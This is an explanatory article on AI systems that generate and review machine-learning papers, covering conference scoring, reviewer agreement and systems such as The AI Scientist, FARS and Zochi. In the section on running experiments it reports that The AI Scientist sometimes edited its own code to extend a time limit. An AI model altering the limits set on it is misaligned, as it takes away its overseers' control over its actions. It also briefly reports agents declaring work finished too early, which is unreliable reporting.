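# AI systems that write and review research papers: costs, review results and shared bias

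## How papers are judged, and what it means for an AI to write or review one

Automated research means using AI systems to choose a scientific question, run the experiments, write the paper and judge the result. Since 2024 several groups have built end-to-end systems, which go from a research topic to a finished paper with no human editing. Others have built AI reviewers, which take a finished paper and return comments, scores or a decision. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, divides research into eight stages, from finding an idea to publicising the paper, and lists AI tools for each.

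Much of this work concerns machine learning itself, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. This is because a machine learning experiment usually happens entirely on a computer, so a program can run it unaided. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, which describes their system The AI Scientist. The field also has a public, numerical way of judging papers, which both the builders and the critics of these systems have borrowed.

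### From submission to decision

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Two of the largest are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Authors submit a paper without their names on it, and other researchers review it.

According to ICLR's guide for its 2026 reviewers, reviewers first bid on the papers they wanted to read. They then had about three weeks, in October 2025, to write reviews that summarised the paper, listed its strengths and weaknesses, and recommended acceptance or rejection. After the reviews were released, authors could reply and revise, and reviewers could change their scores. Each paper also had an area chair, a researcher who oversaw a batch of submissions. The area chair weighed the reviews and the discussion, and could call the reviewers to a meeting about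 a borderline paper. Senior area chairs, according to ICLR's guide for them, kept decisions consistent between area chairs and helped settle borderline papers.

A paper usually gets three to five reviews. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found that about two thirds of ICLR papers in 2024 and 2025 had four. Reviewers sometimes raise their scores after the authors' reply, known as the rebuttal, but rarely lower them. In 2025, 23% of scores rose and 1% fell. The most common change was from just below the acceptance threshold to just above it.

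ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions that year and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. It accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of submissions. Authors withdrew more than 5,000 papers before a decision, so the acceptance rate among papers that reached one was 39%. Acceptance rates from different venues can be compared only if they are calculated the same way.

According to the account ICLR gave with its 2027 submission policies, reviewers should judge a paper's correctness, meaning whether convincing evidence accompanies the main claims, and its significance, meaning whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. The chairs call correctness mostly objective, though verifying it can take a huge amount of work, and significance entirely subjective. Reviewers rarely have time to verify correctness, and the 2026 guide does not require them to open the supplementary material, where authors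 often put their code. Ordinary peer review is therefore close to manuscript-only review, in which the reviewer sees the paper but not the code, logs or data behind it. In artifact-aware review, the reviewer checks the paper against those materials.

Human review also involves some AI. ICLR's 2026 rules let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The chairs ran two detectors on every review and alerted area chairs to those that both flagged as entirely machine-written. A language model may therefore have influenced some of the scores attributed to human reviewers at recent conferences.

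### Workshops and the main conference

A conference also hosts workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme. Papers in the main programme become part of the archival record and count as published, and reviewers expect them to be complete pieces of work. Workshops have lower standards for acceptance and often welcome early or narrow findings. Lu and colleagues sent three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025 that accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%.

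Those two rates understate or overstate the gap in standards by an unknown amount, because the two venues receive different papers. Researchers send the main conference what they think is their strongest work. Still, "passed peer review" can refer to either venue, so a reader needs to know which one is meant.

### The scoring scale

Each ICLR reviewer gives a paper an overall rating, scores its soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, and states their own confidence. Through 2025 the overall rating could be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. For 2026 the conference changed the options to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The older wording in the table is what Sharma, Joachims and Dean gave a model in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), and the newer labels come from the prompts in *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026). Both papers report experiments with AI reviewers.

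| Scale to 2025 | Meaning | 2026 scale | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Strong accept, worth highlighting | 10 | Strong accept |
| 8 | Accept, good paper | 8 | Accept |
| 6 | Marginally above the threshold | 6 | Weak accept |
| 5 | Marginally below the threshold | 4 | Borderline reject |
| 3 | Reject, not good enough | 2 | Reject |
| 1 | Strong reject | 0 | Strong reject |

A 6 marks the threshold on both scales, but their averages are not comparable. If two reviewers lean towards accepting a paper and two lean against, their ratings average 5.5 on the old scale (6, 6, 5 and 5) and 5.0 on the 2026 scale (6, 6, 4 and 4). The published 2026 ratings are also from before the rebuttal, because the chairs reset every score after someone leaked reviewers' identities during the discussion period. ICLR changed the scale again for 2027, to four levels.

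Area chairs use the threshold as a guide but don't have to follow it. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, which also cover earlier years, show that papers accepted in 2024 had an average score of 6.44, compared with 4.73 for rejected papers. But one accepted paper averaged 3.60, and one rejected paper averaged 8.00.

Scores from elsewhere need the same care. Reviewers at the 2025 workshop could give a 7, which is on neither ICLR scale. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited researchers to review papers written by their end-to-end system. They used ICLR's 2026 scale but told the reviewers not to mark a paper down for being short, so a 6 from these reviewers means something somewhat different from a 6 at ICLR.

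### How far two human committees agree

Any test of an AI reviewer against human decisions depends on how reliable those decisions are. NeurIPS measured this in 2021 by sending about 10% of submissions, 882 papers, to two committees that worked independently. The committees made different acceptance decisions on 23% of these papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

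Most submissions fail, so two committees can agree on many rejections without much insight. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would disagree on 37.5% of them. The list of accepted papers is a better measure of consistency, and about half of it would change if the conference ran the process again. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of about 0.58, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Squaring that figure shows that one committee's scores can account for about a third of the variation in the other's. Discussion among reviewers barely helped, since the correlation was 0.575 before it and 0.586 after.

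The first round of reviewing seems to have become less informative since. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a statistical model to five years of first-round ICLR ratings. They then simulated the 2027 conference, with its 40,458 reviewed papers and roughly three reviews for each. When they repeated the simulation with new reviewers, 47% of the accepted papers were accepted again, compared with 32% expected by chance. A paper in the top tenth for quality was rejected one time in four, up from one in eight for 2023. At least through 2025, the cause seems to be that more papers sat close to the acceptance threshold, where an ordinary difference of opinion decides the outcome. Reviewers do not seem to have become more careless, since those rating the same paper disagreed about as much as before. These results come from a model in which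 "quality" means whatever independent reviewers of a paper have in common, which can include a shared mistake.

Even a flawless AI reviewer would disagree with many conference decisions, because many of those decisions would have gone the other way with a different committee. High agreement with humans is therefore evidence of an AI reviewer's skill only up to a point, and low agreement can result from inconsistent committee decisions as well as from the reviewer's mistakes.

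### Measuring a reviewer against the decisions

Researchers usually test an AI reviewer on papers that a conference has already accepted or rejected. Suppose a conference accepted 30 of 100 papers and rejected the other 70, and a lenient AI reviewer would accept 27 of the 30 and 35 of the 70. Its false negative rate, the share of accepted papers that it wrongly rejects, is 3 out of 30, or 10%. Its false positive rate, the share of rejected papers that it wrongly accepts, is 35 out of 70, or 50%. "Wrongly" here means only that the reviewer disagreed with the conference's decision.

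Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of accepted papers that a reviewer judges correctly and the share of rejected papers that it judges correctly. A reviewer that gets 90% of the accepted papers and 50% of the rejected ones right has a balanced accuracy of 70%. Plain accuracy is the share of all papers that the reviewer judges correctly.

| Reviewer | Accepts, of the 30 | Accepts, of the 70 | False negative rate | False positive rate | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
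|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 27 | 35 | 10% | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Strict | 15 | 7 | 50% | 10% | 78% | 70% |
| Always rejects | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 70% | 50% |

The bottom row shows the reason for using balanced accuracy. A program that rejects every paper without reading it scores 70% on plain accuracy, better than the lenient reviewer, because most of the papers were in fact rejected. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the average of getting all of the rejected papers right and none of the accepted ones. A coin toss also scores 0.5, so a useful reviewer has to score higher.

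Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it doesn't show which kind of error a reviewer tends to make. In the first two rows, the lenient and strict reviewers both score 70%, though the lenient one would accept many weak papers and the strict one would reject half of the good ones. Readers therefore need to see the error rates as well. Some studies add the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct acceptances divided by that same number plus all the errors. The formula leaves out correct rejections, so a reviewer that always rejects scores zero.

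Human committees lean towards strictness by these measures. Lu and colleagues take their human figures from the NeurIPS experiment, where one committee tested against the other had a false positive rate of 0.17, a false negative rate of 0.52 and a balanced accuracy of 0.66. That 0.66 has become the usual benchmark for AI reviewers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because they tested their AI reviewer on ICLR papers and the human figure comes from NeurIPS papers.

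### Language models, agents and model families

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, adds one of them to the text, and repeats. Trained on enough material, it can write prose and code, and comment on a paper. The text a user supplies to set the task is called the prompt.

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as searching the literature or running code, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. The loop repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. This lets an AI run experiments as well as describe them. In the FARS system, for example, one agent plans an experiment, a second checks the plan against the original proposal, and the first then runs the code and saves the output for the agents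 that write the paper.

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share training data, methods or a base model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. One end-to-end system may use models from several families. The version of The AI Scientist that starts without a human-written code template by default used OpenAI's o3 to generate ideas and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write code. Lu and colleagues' AI reviewer ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, so it shared a family with the model that generated ideas but not with the one that wrote code.

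A prompt alone can turn a model into a reviewer. The simplest prompts in *Who Pays for Open Review?* tell the model that it is reviewing an ICLR 2026 submission, list the six ratings and ask for a rating and a confidence level. Other versions add a reviewer persona and the aspects to judge, or supply the paper as images of its pages. Lu and colleagues tell the model that it is a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue and give it the NeurIPS guidelines, with only the manuscript to judge. Because a model can return a different review each time it runs, they collect five reviews, then have the model act as area chair and reach a decision from all five. Combining five runs of one model reduces random variation but does not remove any bias that is present in every run.

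### Three views of AI authors and AI reviewers

There are three views of these systems. The first is that AI can already carry a study from idea to paper. The second is that AI can review papers usefully, at a time when human reviewers are scarce. The third is that an AI reviewer rewards the biases it shares with an AI author, including self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from others. People often hold the first two views together, and the third bears on both because builders of end-to-end systems use AI reviewers to measure their progress. People disagree about how much a generated paper costs once failed runs and human checking are included, and about whether a high score from an AI reviewer means a paper is good. They also disagree about whether any favour towards AI-written work comes from a shared model family, a style common to all AI text,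 or leniency, and about what would correct it. The main candidates are panels of different models, checks of code and data, and human reviewers.

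## The case that AI can carry a study from idea to paper

The case that AI can already do a complete study rests mainly on two systems. The AI Scientist comes from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and from university researchers in Britain and Canada. FARS (Fully Automated Research System) comes from a company called Analemma.

In a March 2026 *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues say that their system, The AI Scientist, performs every step of a study and that human reviewers scored one of its papers above a workshop's acceptance threshold. They also argue that its papers improve as the underlying models improve. They cite evidence that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles about every seven months, and expect many of the system's coding failures to disappear soon. Tang and colleagues at Analemma conclude that automated research at scale is already feasible because their system,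 FARS, wrote 166 papers in one continuous run, with nobody intervening in a project once it had started.

Both groups claim that a program can take a broad topic, form a hypothesis, test it and write up the result, and that reviewers will sometimes think the paper is good enough. Neither group claims that AI matches the best human scientists.

### Finding an idea

The 2024 version of the AI Scientist starts from a template, a small human-written program that trains a model by a known method, and its studies are variations on that program. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version that writes its code from scratch.

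In the template version, a language model reads the template and proposes an experiment that would change it. The model gives the idea a title, a plan and ratings from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility, and the program adds the idea to an archive. Each new request to the model includes the archive, so later ideas can build on earlier ones or avoid repeating them. In the template-free version, OpenAI's o3 writes something like the abstract of a paper, with a hypothesis, planned experiments and likely risks, before any code exists.

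Both versions check whether an idea is new by searching Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. In the template version, the model can make up to ten rounds of queries and sees the abstracts of the top ten results each time. It then labels the idea novel or not, and the program discards ideas that overlap too much with existing work.

This filter can be weak. Lu and colleagues published the archive from one run on "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data. The model rated each of its first 22 ideas 8 or 9 for interest, and the novelty check rejected only one of them. The team acknowledges that the system can write a whole paper without detecting that someone has already explored the idea, and that separate runs often produce very similar ideas. But one of the system's proposals closely resembled a study that a human team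 later published in the journal *Physica D*, although Lu and colleagues say the humans carried out the idea better.

### Running the experiments

The 2024 version ran up to five experiments in a fixed order, each building on the one before. Yamada and colleagues found that this often led to short-sighted work, so they replaced the fixed order with a tree search. Each node in the tree is one attempt at the experiment, with its code, results and graphs. The system can extend several nodes at once and drop unproductive branches. The search has four stages, and the best node from each becomes the starting point of the next.

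| Stage | Work | Ends when | Nodes allowed in the workshop trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Get a simple version of the experiment working | A basic prototype runs | 21 |
| 2. Tuning | Adjust settings such as the learning rate | Training is stable on at least two datasets | 12 |
| 3. Main experiments | Carry out the research plan | The budget runs out | 12 |
| 4. Ablation studies | Remove or change parts of the method to see what each contributes | The budget runs out | 12 |

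Every node goes through the same cycle, which can last up to an hour:

1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and the Python code for it.
2. The program runs the code. If the code crashes, the program saves the error message and marks the node "buggy".
3. If the code runs, the system draws graphs of the results.
4. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which can read images, inspects the graphs. A missing legend or a misleading axis also makes the node buggy.
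5. A node that passes both checks counts as non-buggy, and the system keeps it as a candidate for further work.

The system then chooses which nodes to extend. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, GPT-4o picks a working node by comparing the candidates' results, training progress and graph quality. For the workshop trial, the team set the probability of repair to 1, so the system prioritized repairs but made no more than three in a row. At the end of each stage, a language model selects the best node, and the system repeats that experiment with different random starting points to measure the average result and its spread.

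One published tree began with the question of whether slowing part of a network's learning would stop it relying on shortcuts. The first node built a set of handwritten digits in which colour gave a misleading clue to the answer. Later nodes fixed a crash, balanced the groups of digits and colours, and added two larger image datasets. The last stage varied parts of the method, such as the length of a warm-up period.

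The buggy label covers crashes and bad graphs, but a badly designed experiment can run without an error and produce a clean graph. Language models also comment on the code, which can catch some of these mistakes. Lu and colleagues still found experiments in which information from the text a model was supposed to predict had leaked into its input, making the results look much better than they were. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster, so Lu and colleagues recommend running the system in a restricted environment.

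### Writing and reviewing the paper

The program condenses its experimental record into a summary and combines the saved results into final figures. A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 then drafts the whole paper and revises it over several rounds. The program searches Semantic Scholar for references for up to 20 rounds and writes a reason for each citation. GPT-4o checks that the captions match the figures. The process takes several hours, up to about 15.

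In the system's last step, OpenAI's o4-mini reviews the paper using only the manuscript. Lu and colleagues report that its decisions match those of conferences about as well as two human committees match each other. The system doesn't revise the paper in response to the review.

For example, one paper from the 2024 version proposed a new design for a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise. The team found that the paper's main figures exactly matched the experimental logs, and the new method did improve results on some of the test datasets. But the paper described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", and it named the wrong computer hardware because the system had no information about the hardware used. Its explanation for the method's success may also have been wrong. The team rated the system at about the level of an early-stage researcher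 who can carry out an idea competently but may not fully understand why it works.

### The workshop trial

The best-known evidence comes from a workshop at ICLR 2025 called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invited papers on deep learning methods that had failed or disappointed. The team submitted its three AI-generated papers only to this workshop, with permission from the conference's leaders, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board. The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Its reviewers knew that some were AI-generated but not which ones, and they could decline to review any that might be AI-generated.

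One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold and in about the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell below the threshold. The team had decided in advance to withdraw every AI-generated paper because the field had no agreed rules for publishing such work. The successful paper therefore never reached the final decision stage, though the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

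The paper tested whether a penalty during training would help a neural network handle arithmetic expressions that combine familiar parts in new ways. The penalty discouraged large changes between the network's internal representations of one symbol and the next. It brought no significant improvement and sometimes made the results worse. The result suited a workshop on negative results, and the reviewers praised the paper for reporting it clearly. They also wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should have worked, and tests on more tasks and other kinds of network. One of the reviewers who gave it a 6 reported low confidence, meaning they may well have missed central parts of the paper.

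The team's own inspection found more serious problems. The program had generated the training and test examples at random without checking for duplicates, and about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. A network can answer repeated examples from memory, so the test was a poor measure of generalisation. The paper also described the penalty unclearly, and one reviewer's summary places it in the wrong part of the network. For the invention of the network type used, the paper credited a 2016 textbook instead of the original 1997 paper. Neither of the two reviews that Lu and colleagues reproduce mentions the duplicated data, which was visible only in the code.

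These results came from older models than the defaults listed in the *Nature* paper. The version of Claude Sonnet 4 that the team used dates from May 2025, a month after Yamada and colleagues first reported the trial. Lu and colleagues also list Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing code, and that model was probably the one used for the workshop papers.

### Human selection and the conference standard

Critics can object that people chose the papers. The team filtered the system's output three times, first the ideas, then the experiments and finally the drafts.

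| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts at the chosen idea | Drafts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for arithmetic expressions | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold |
| Effect of wrong labels on a model's confidence | 25, shared with the paper above | 6 | 7 | Below |
| Detecting crop pests in images | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below |

The researchers looked for ideas that fitted the workshop and seemed achievable, code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and drafts without broken citations or missing figures. For the pest paper, they also chose several real-world datasets and changed the prompt to encourage practical topics.

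Lu and colleagues reply that nobody edited the papers. Without the filtering, the system would have produced the same three papers alongside many weaker ones, at a higher total cost. This fairly answers the charge that people did the research, but it doesn't show how often the system produces an acceptable paper. The team submitted only three of 37 drafts, and the one that succeeded was chosen from the largest set of candidates. Someone also has to find the good papers. Checking whether the code implements the idea takes scientific judgement, and the system's built-in reviewer can't do it because it never sees the code.

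The workshop's standard is a separate reason for doubt. It accepted 70% of submissions, so three typical papers would have produced about two acceptances. The AI Scientist got one, though with so few papers the difference could easily be chance. The team reviewed all three submissions themselves and judged that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main ICLR conference's standard. Their AI reviewer also rated all three below the conference standard. After they adjusted its prompt for a workshop, it rated only the accepted paper above the workshop standard.

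Lu and colleagues accept this. They write that the system can't yet meet the standards of top venues, or even consistently meet those of workshops, and they advise readers to treat its papers as hints of promising ideas rather than take their findings at face value. The trial therefore supports only the claim that, by early 2025, an AI system could produce, without human editing, a paper that workshop reviewers would accept, if people chose which papers to send.

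### Better models and longer searches

The argument that this is only a beginning depends on two trends. The first is that papers from newer models score higher. Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with a series of models, from GPT-4 in 2023 to a mid-2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and plotted the average score of the papers against each model's release date. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517), and if there were no real trend, a pattern this strong would appear less than once in 100,000 times.

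For the second trend, the team used only Claude Sonnet 4 and varied the number of nodes in the last two stages of the search. Average scores rose as the total went from 4 nodes to 32, but stayed at around 4 or below on a ten-point scale. A 4 means "borderline reject" at a conference, which the team considers roughly borderline for a workshop.

The system's own AI reviewer gave all of these scores. It judged only the manuscripts, so the scores could have risen because the models wrote more convincingly about equally weak experiments. The samples were also small. Each point on the first plot is an average of three or six papers, all based on three ideas. Each point on the second represents 30 reviews, five for each of six papers, which give much less independent evidence than reviews of 30 separate papers would.

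Human readers gave some support to the AI reviewer's ranking. When the team read papers from the template version, they also ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and GPT-4o second. The models differed partly in basic reliability. In one research area, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 37 of 51 ideas into finished papers, while GPT-4o finished only 16 because it struggled with the typesetting code. Finishing more papers is a real improvement that doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste, but it is little evidence of better science.

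### FARS and research at scale

Analemma designed its experiment to avoid selection bias. FARS ran in public for 417 hours, and the company released all 166 completed papers, including weak ones and negative results. Human reviewers began assessing them in March 2026 and rated most below the acceptance threshold.

FARS also uses a more modest definition of a paper. Each project needs one clear hypothesis and a real attempt to test it, and a well-tested hypothesis counts as a success even if it proves false. The work passes through four stages.

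To develop an idea, a lead agent searches papers and public code for gaps and writes a proposal. Other agents summarise the literature, criticise weak ideas and decide whether to accept the proposal, reject it or send it back. After repeated failures the system uses its best draft, so some proposals go ahead without being accepted.

**Planning.** Tang and colleagues found that agents tend to rush through a long study in one go and announce too early that they have finished. A planning agent therefore breaks the study into ordered tasks with specific instructions. The tasks are to set up the software, run existing methods for comparison, test the new method, decide whether the evidence justifies going on, and analyse the results.

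**Experiment.** A controlling program gives the agent these tasks one at a time. After each one, it checks that the expected output exists rather than relying only on the agent's report. If the main experiments don't support the hypothesis, FARS skips the further analysis and keeps the negative result.

One agent decides which claims the evidence supports and outlines them, linking each to the experiment behind it. A second agent writes the paper from that outline, and the system then checks the numbers in the draft against the saved results.

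All four stages share a workspace that stores every proposal, plan, piece of code, log and draft. The agents use it as memory, and outsiders can use it to check how a paper was produced. The AI Scientist also keeps a detailed record of its experiments, but Analemma published the workspace files for the whole run, so readers can examine the failures as well as the successes.

The 166 papers covered 67 topics within AI. Analemma gave FARS nine starting topics, such as memory in AI agents and continual learning, and let it look beyond them. FARS stayed within those nine for 72 papers and found its own topics for the other 94. The largest of these was AI safety and alignment, with 13 papers. FARS ran many projects at once on a cluster of 160 graphics processors, finishing a paper every two and a half hours on average, though a single study could take far longer.

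FARS provides better evidence than the workshop trial that the process works without a person choosing the ideas or rescuing failed runs. People still chose the field, the starting topics and the rules. They also built a library of instructions for common research software and set up the computing environment so that agents wouldn't spend time on installation problems. Before Analemma posted a small number of the papers to the preprint server arXiv, people checked their facts and citations and compared them with the stored files, but didn't change the ideas or results.

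### Other accepted papers

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, has the strongest result by prestige of venue. According to Intology's *zochi publishes a paper*, ACL 2025, the leading conference on language processing, accepted a Zochi paper about bypassing the safety training of language models for its main programme. ACL (2025) accepted 1,700 papers for that programme from more than 8,300 submissions, or about one in five. Intology reports that the senior reviewer's final score placed the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions.

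Intology says that people supplied only the general research area, and that Zochi chose the specific direction, ran the experiments and wrote the text. But people made the figures, formatted the citations, corrected small errors and checked all the results and code before submission. They also wrote the replies to the reviewers, which could have affected the outcome, since a rebuttal can raise reviewers' scores. Intology submitted only this one paper, which it had judged worth publishing, so the acceptance doesn't show how often Zochi succeeds.

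Zochi's paper passed a much harder test than The AI Scientist's, but with more human help, whereas The AI Scientist's paper was not edited at all. Intology calls Zochi the first AI system to "independently" pass peer review at a conference of this rank. "Independently" describes the experiments more accurately than the whole path to publication.

Earlier in 2025, Intology had also placed Zochi papers in ICLR workshops, and a company called Autoscience had submitted papers by its system Carl for peer review. Lu and colleagues, who built a competing system, say people steered Zochi's experiments and made its figures at that stage. They also say Carl's papers went to a "Tiny Papers" track with a lower standard than an ordinary workshop, and that reviewers on average recommended rejecting each one. People had written the related-work sections of Carl's papers and edited several other sections.

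Tang and colleagues describe several other systems that automate the search for results without aiming mainly at conference acceptance. CodeScientist, from 2025, ran hundreds of experiments and returned 19 possible discoveries, of which 6 survived checks by its developers and outside experts. DeepScientist generated thousands of ideas and tested more than a thousand. It worked on only three problems, starting each from the best existing human method. Robin, described in 2026, works in biology, and people carry out its laboratory experiments between rounds of AI analysis.

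Kong and colleagues conclude that, as of June 2026, end-to-end systems had not consistently reached the standard of major venues. They also find that ideas that look good as proposals often prove worse when an AI system tries to carry them out.

### Research tasks in late 2026

More recent figures from OpenAI cover individual research tasks instead of whole papers. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

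The agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI still described people as "central to AI development".

A doubling in seven months supports Lu and colleagues' expectation of rapid progress without relying on their AI reviewer. But OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to give to agents, so the tasks may not represent research in general, and they leave out much of the work of deciding what to study.

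A whole study also requires many such tasks to go right. If it consisted of five tasks, each with a 46% chance of success, an agent with one attempt at each would complete all five about 2% of the time. With three attempts at each, it would complete all five about 42% of the time, as long as the attempts were independent and the agent could recognise a failure. The AI Scientist's tree search and the checks between tasks in FARS both work on this principle. They help most with errors that are easy to detect, such as a crash, and much less with errors like the duplicated test data in the workshop paper, which didn't stop the code from running.

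## The case that AI can review papers usefully

Supporters of AI reviewing make two claims, which need different evidence. The stronger claim is that an AI reviewer can decide whether to accept a paper in place of a human. The weaker one is that it can help the people who decide, for example by catching errors they would miss.

Both claims are attractive to conferences that are short of reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. The conference needed over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process, nearly three times as many as in 2025.

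### Matching conference decisions

The best-known evidence for the stronger claim comes from the Automated Reviewer, the part of The AI Scientist that judges finished papers. OpenAI's o4-mini writes five reviews of a paper, then acts as area chair and makes a decision based on them. Its instructions as area chair are to be critical and cautious, look for consensus and respect every reviewer's opinion.

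Lu and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on ICLR papers with known decisions. Because o4-mini might have seen some of those decisions in training, they tested 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 separately from papers from 2025, which came out after o4-mini's training data ended. The human figures below come from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | F1 score |
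|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy was 0.69 on the older papers, slightly better than the human committee's, and 0.66 on the newer ones, equal to the committee's. The drop is within the margin of error, so knowing past decisions probably helped it very little.

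But the human committee and the Automated Reviewer made opposite errors, despite their similar averages. The committee was strict, while the Automated Reviewer rejected few of the accepted papers and accepted about half of the rejected ones.

Suppose a conference would accept 30 papers out of 100. At the human error rates, a second committee would accept about 26 papers, 14 from those 30 and 12 from the other 70, so 55% of its choices would match the conference's. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 61 papers, 25 from the 30 and 36 from the other 70. Only 41% of its choices would match, compared with 30% if it had picked at random. A conference with room for 30 papers would have to reject about half of the Automated Reviewer's choices. The comparison is approximate because the human error rates come from a different set of papers.

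The difference in papers matters even more for the F1 score, on which the Automated Reviewer seems to beat humans easily. F1 tends to rise when a larger share of the test papers were accepted. ICLR had accepted about 44% of the 2025 test papers, while the NeurIPS committee used as the reference had accepted 27%. If the Automated Reviewer made errors at the same rates on a set with 27% accepted, its F1 score would fall from 0.67 to about 0.51, almost the same as the human score. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the different papers could explain its higher score.

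### Changing how strict the reviewer is

A different prompt can make the Automated Reviewer much stricter. In a smaller test, Lu and colleagues told it to reject papers when unsure. The false positive rate fell from 0.45 to 0.18, and the false negative rate rose from 0.15 to 0.41. In the example above, the stricter reviewer would accept about 30 papers, and 58% of them would be among the 30 the conference accepted, which is slightly better than the second human committee. When the team told it to accept papers when unsure, it accepted every paper the conference had accepted and 88% of those the conference had rejected.

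Changing the model had similarly large effects. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o rejected 88% of the accepted papers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the rejected ones. The margins of error in these tests were up to about 11 percentage points. The team kept the standard prompt because neither instruction meaningfully improved the overall results.

The result with the stricter prompt is better evidence than the headline result that AI could replace a decision, though it would need a larger test on papers published after the model's training. It also shows how arbitrary a language model's yes-or-no verdict can be. A conference that relied on such verdicts would set its acceptance rate by choosing a model and a sentence in the prompt.

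One way around this is to ignore the verdicts, rank the papers by score and accept as many as there is room for. The usual measure of a ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random scoring would get 0.5. The Automated Reviewer got 0.69 on the older papers and 0.65 on those from 2025. *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform for human and AI scientists, reports 0.78 for its own AI reviewers, measured against final human decisions. Even at 0.78, the AI ranks a rejected paper above an accepted one in more than a fifth of such pairs.

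### Agents4Science 2025

One conference used AI reviewers to choose which papers human experts would review. Agents4Science, which Stanford University and the company Together AI held online in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as its main author but allowed human co-authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), who include the organisers, report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored the remaining 253. Each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 out of 6 then went to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organisers considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

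The AI reviewers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all given the same prompt, based on the NeurIPS 2025 guidelines. To calibrate them, the organisers had them score anonymised papers from ICLR 2022 and 2025, and kept rewording the instructions to increase the correlation between their scores and the average human scores. Scores can correlate strongly with human scores even if one reviewer scores every paper higher, which may be why the three models still differed so much in how high their scores were.

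| AI reviewer | Average score, from 1 to 6 | Average distance from the human expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's average score was above the cut-off for the next round. In one review it called a paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that the authors hadn't finished the experiments or had reported only the good results. But the AI reviewers did find real mistakes. All three found that one paper's abstract didn't match its contents, and one found a result that appeared as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

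The distances in the table cover only the 79 papers that the AI reviewers scored highest, which are likely to include some they overrated. The conference shows that AI reviewers can shorten a list of papers, but no human expert reviewed the 174 complete papers they screened out, so nobody knows how many good ones they rejected.

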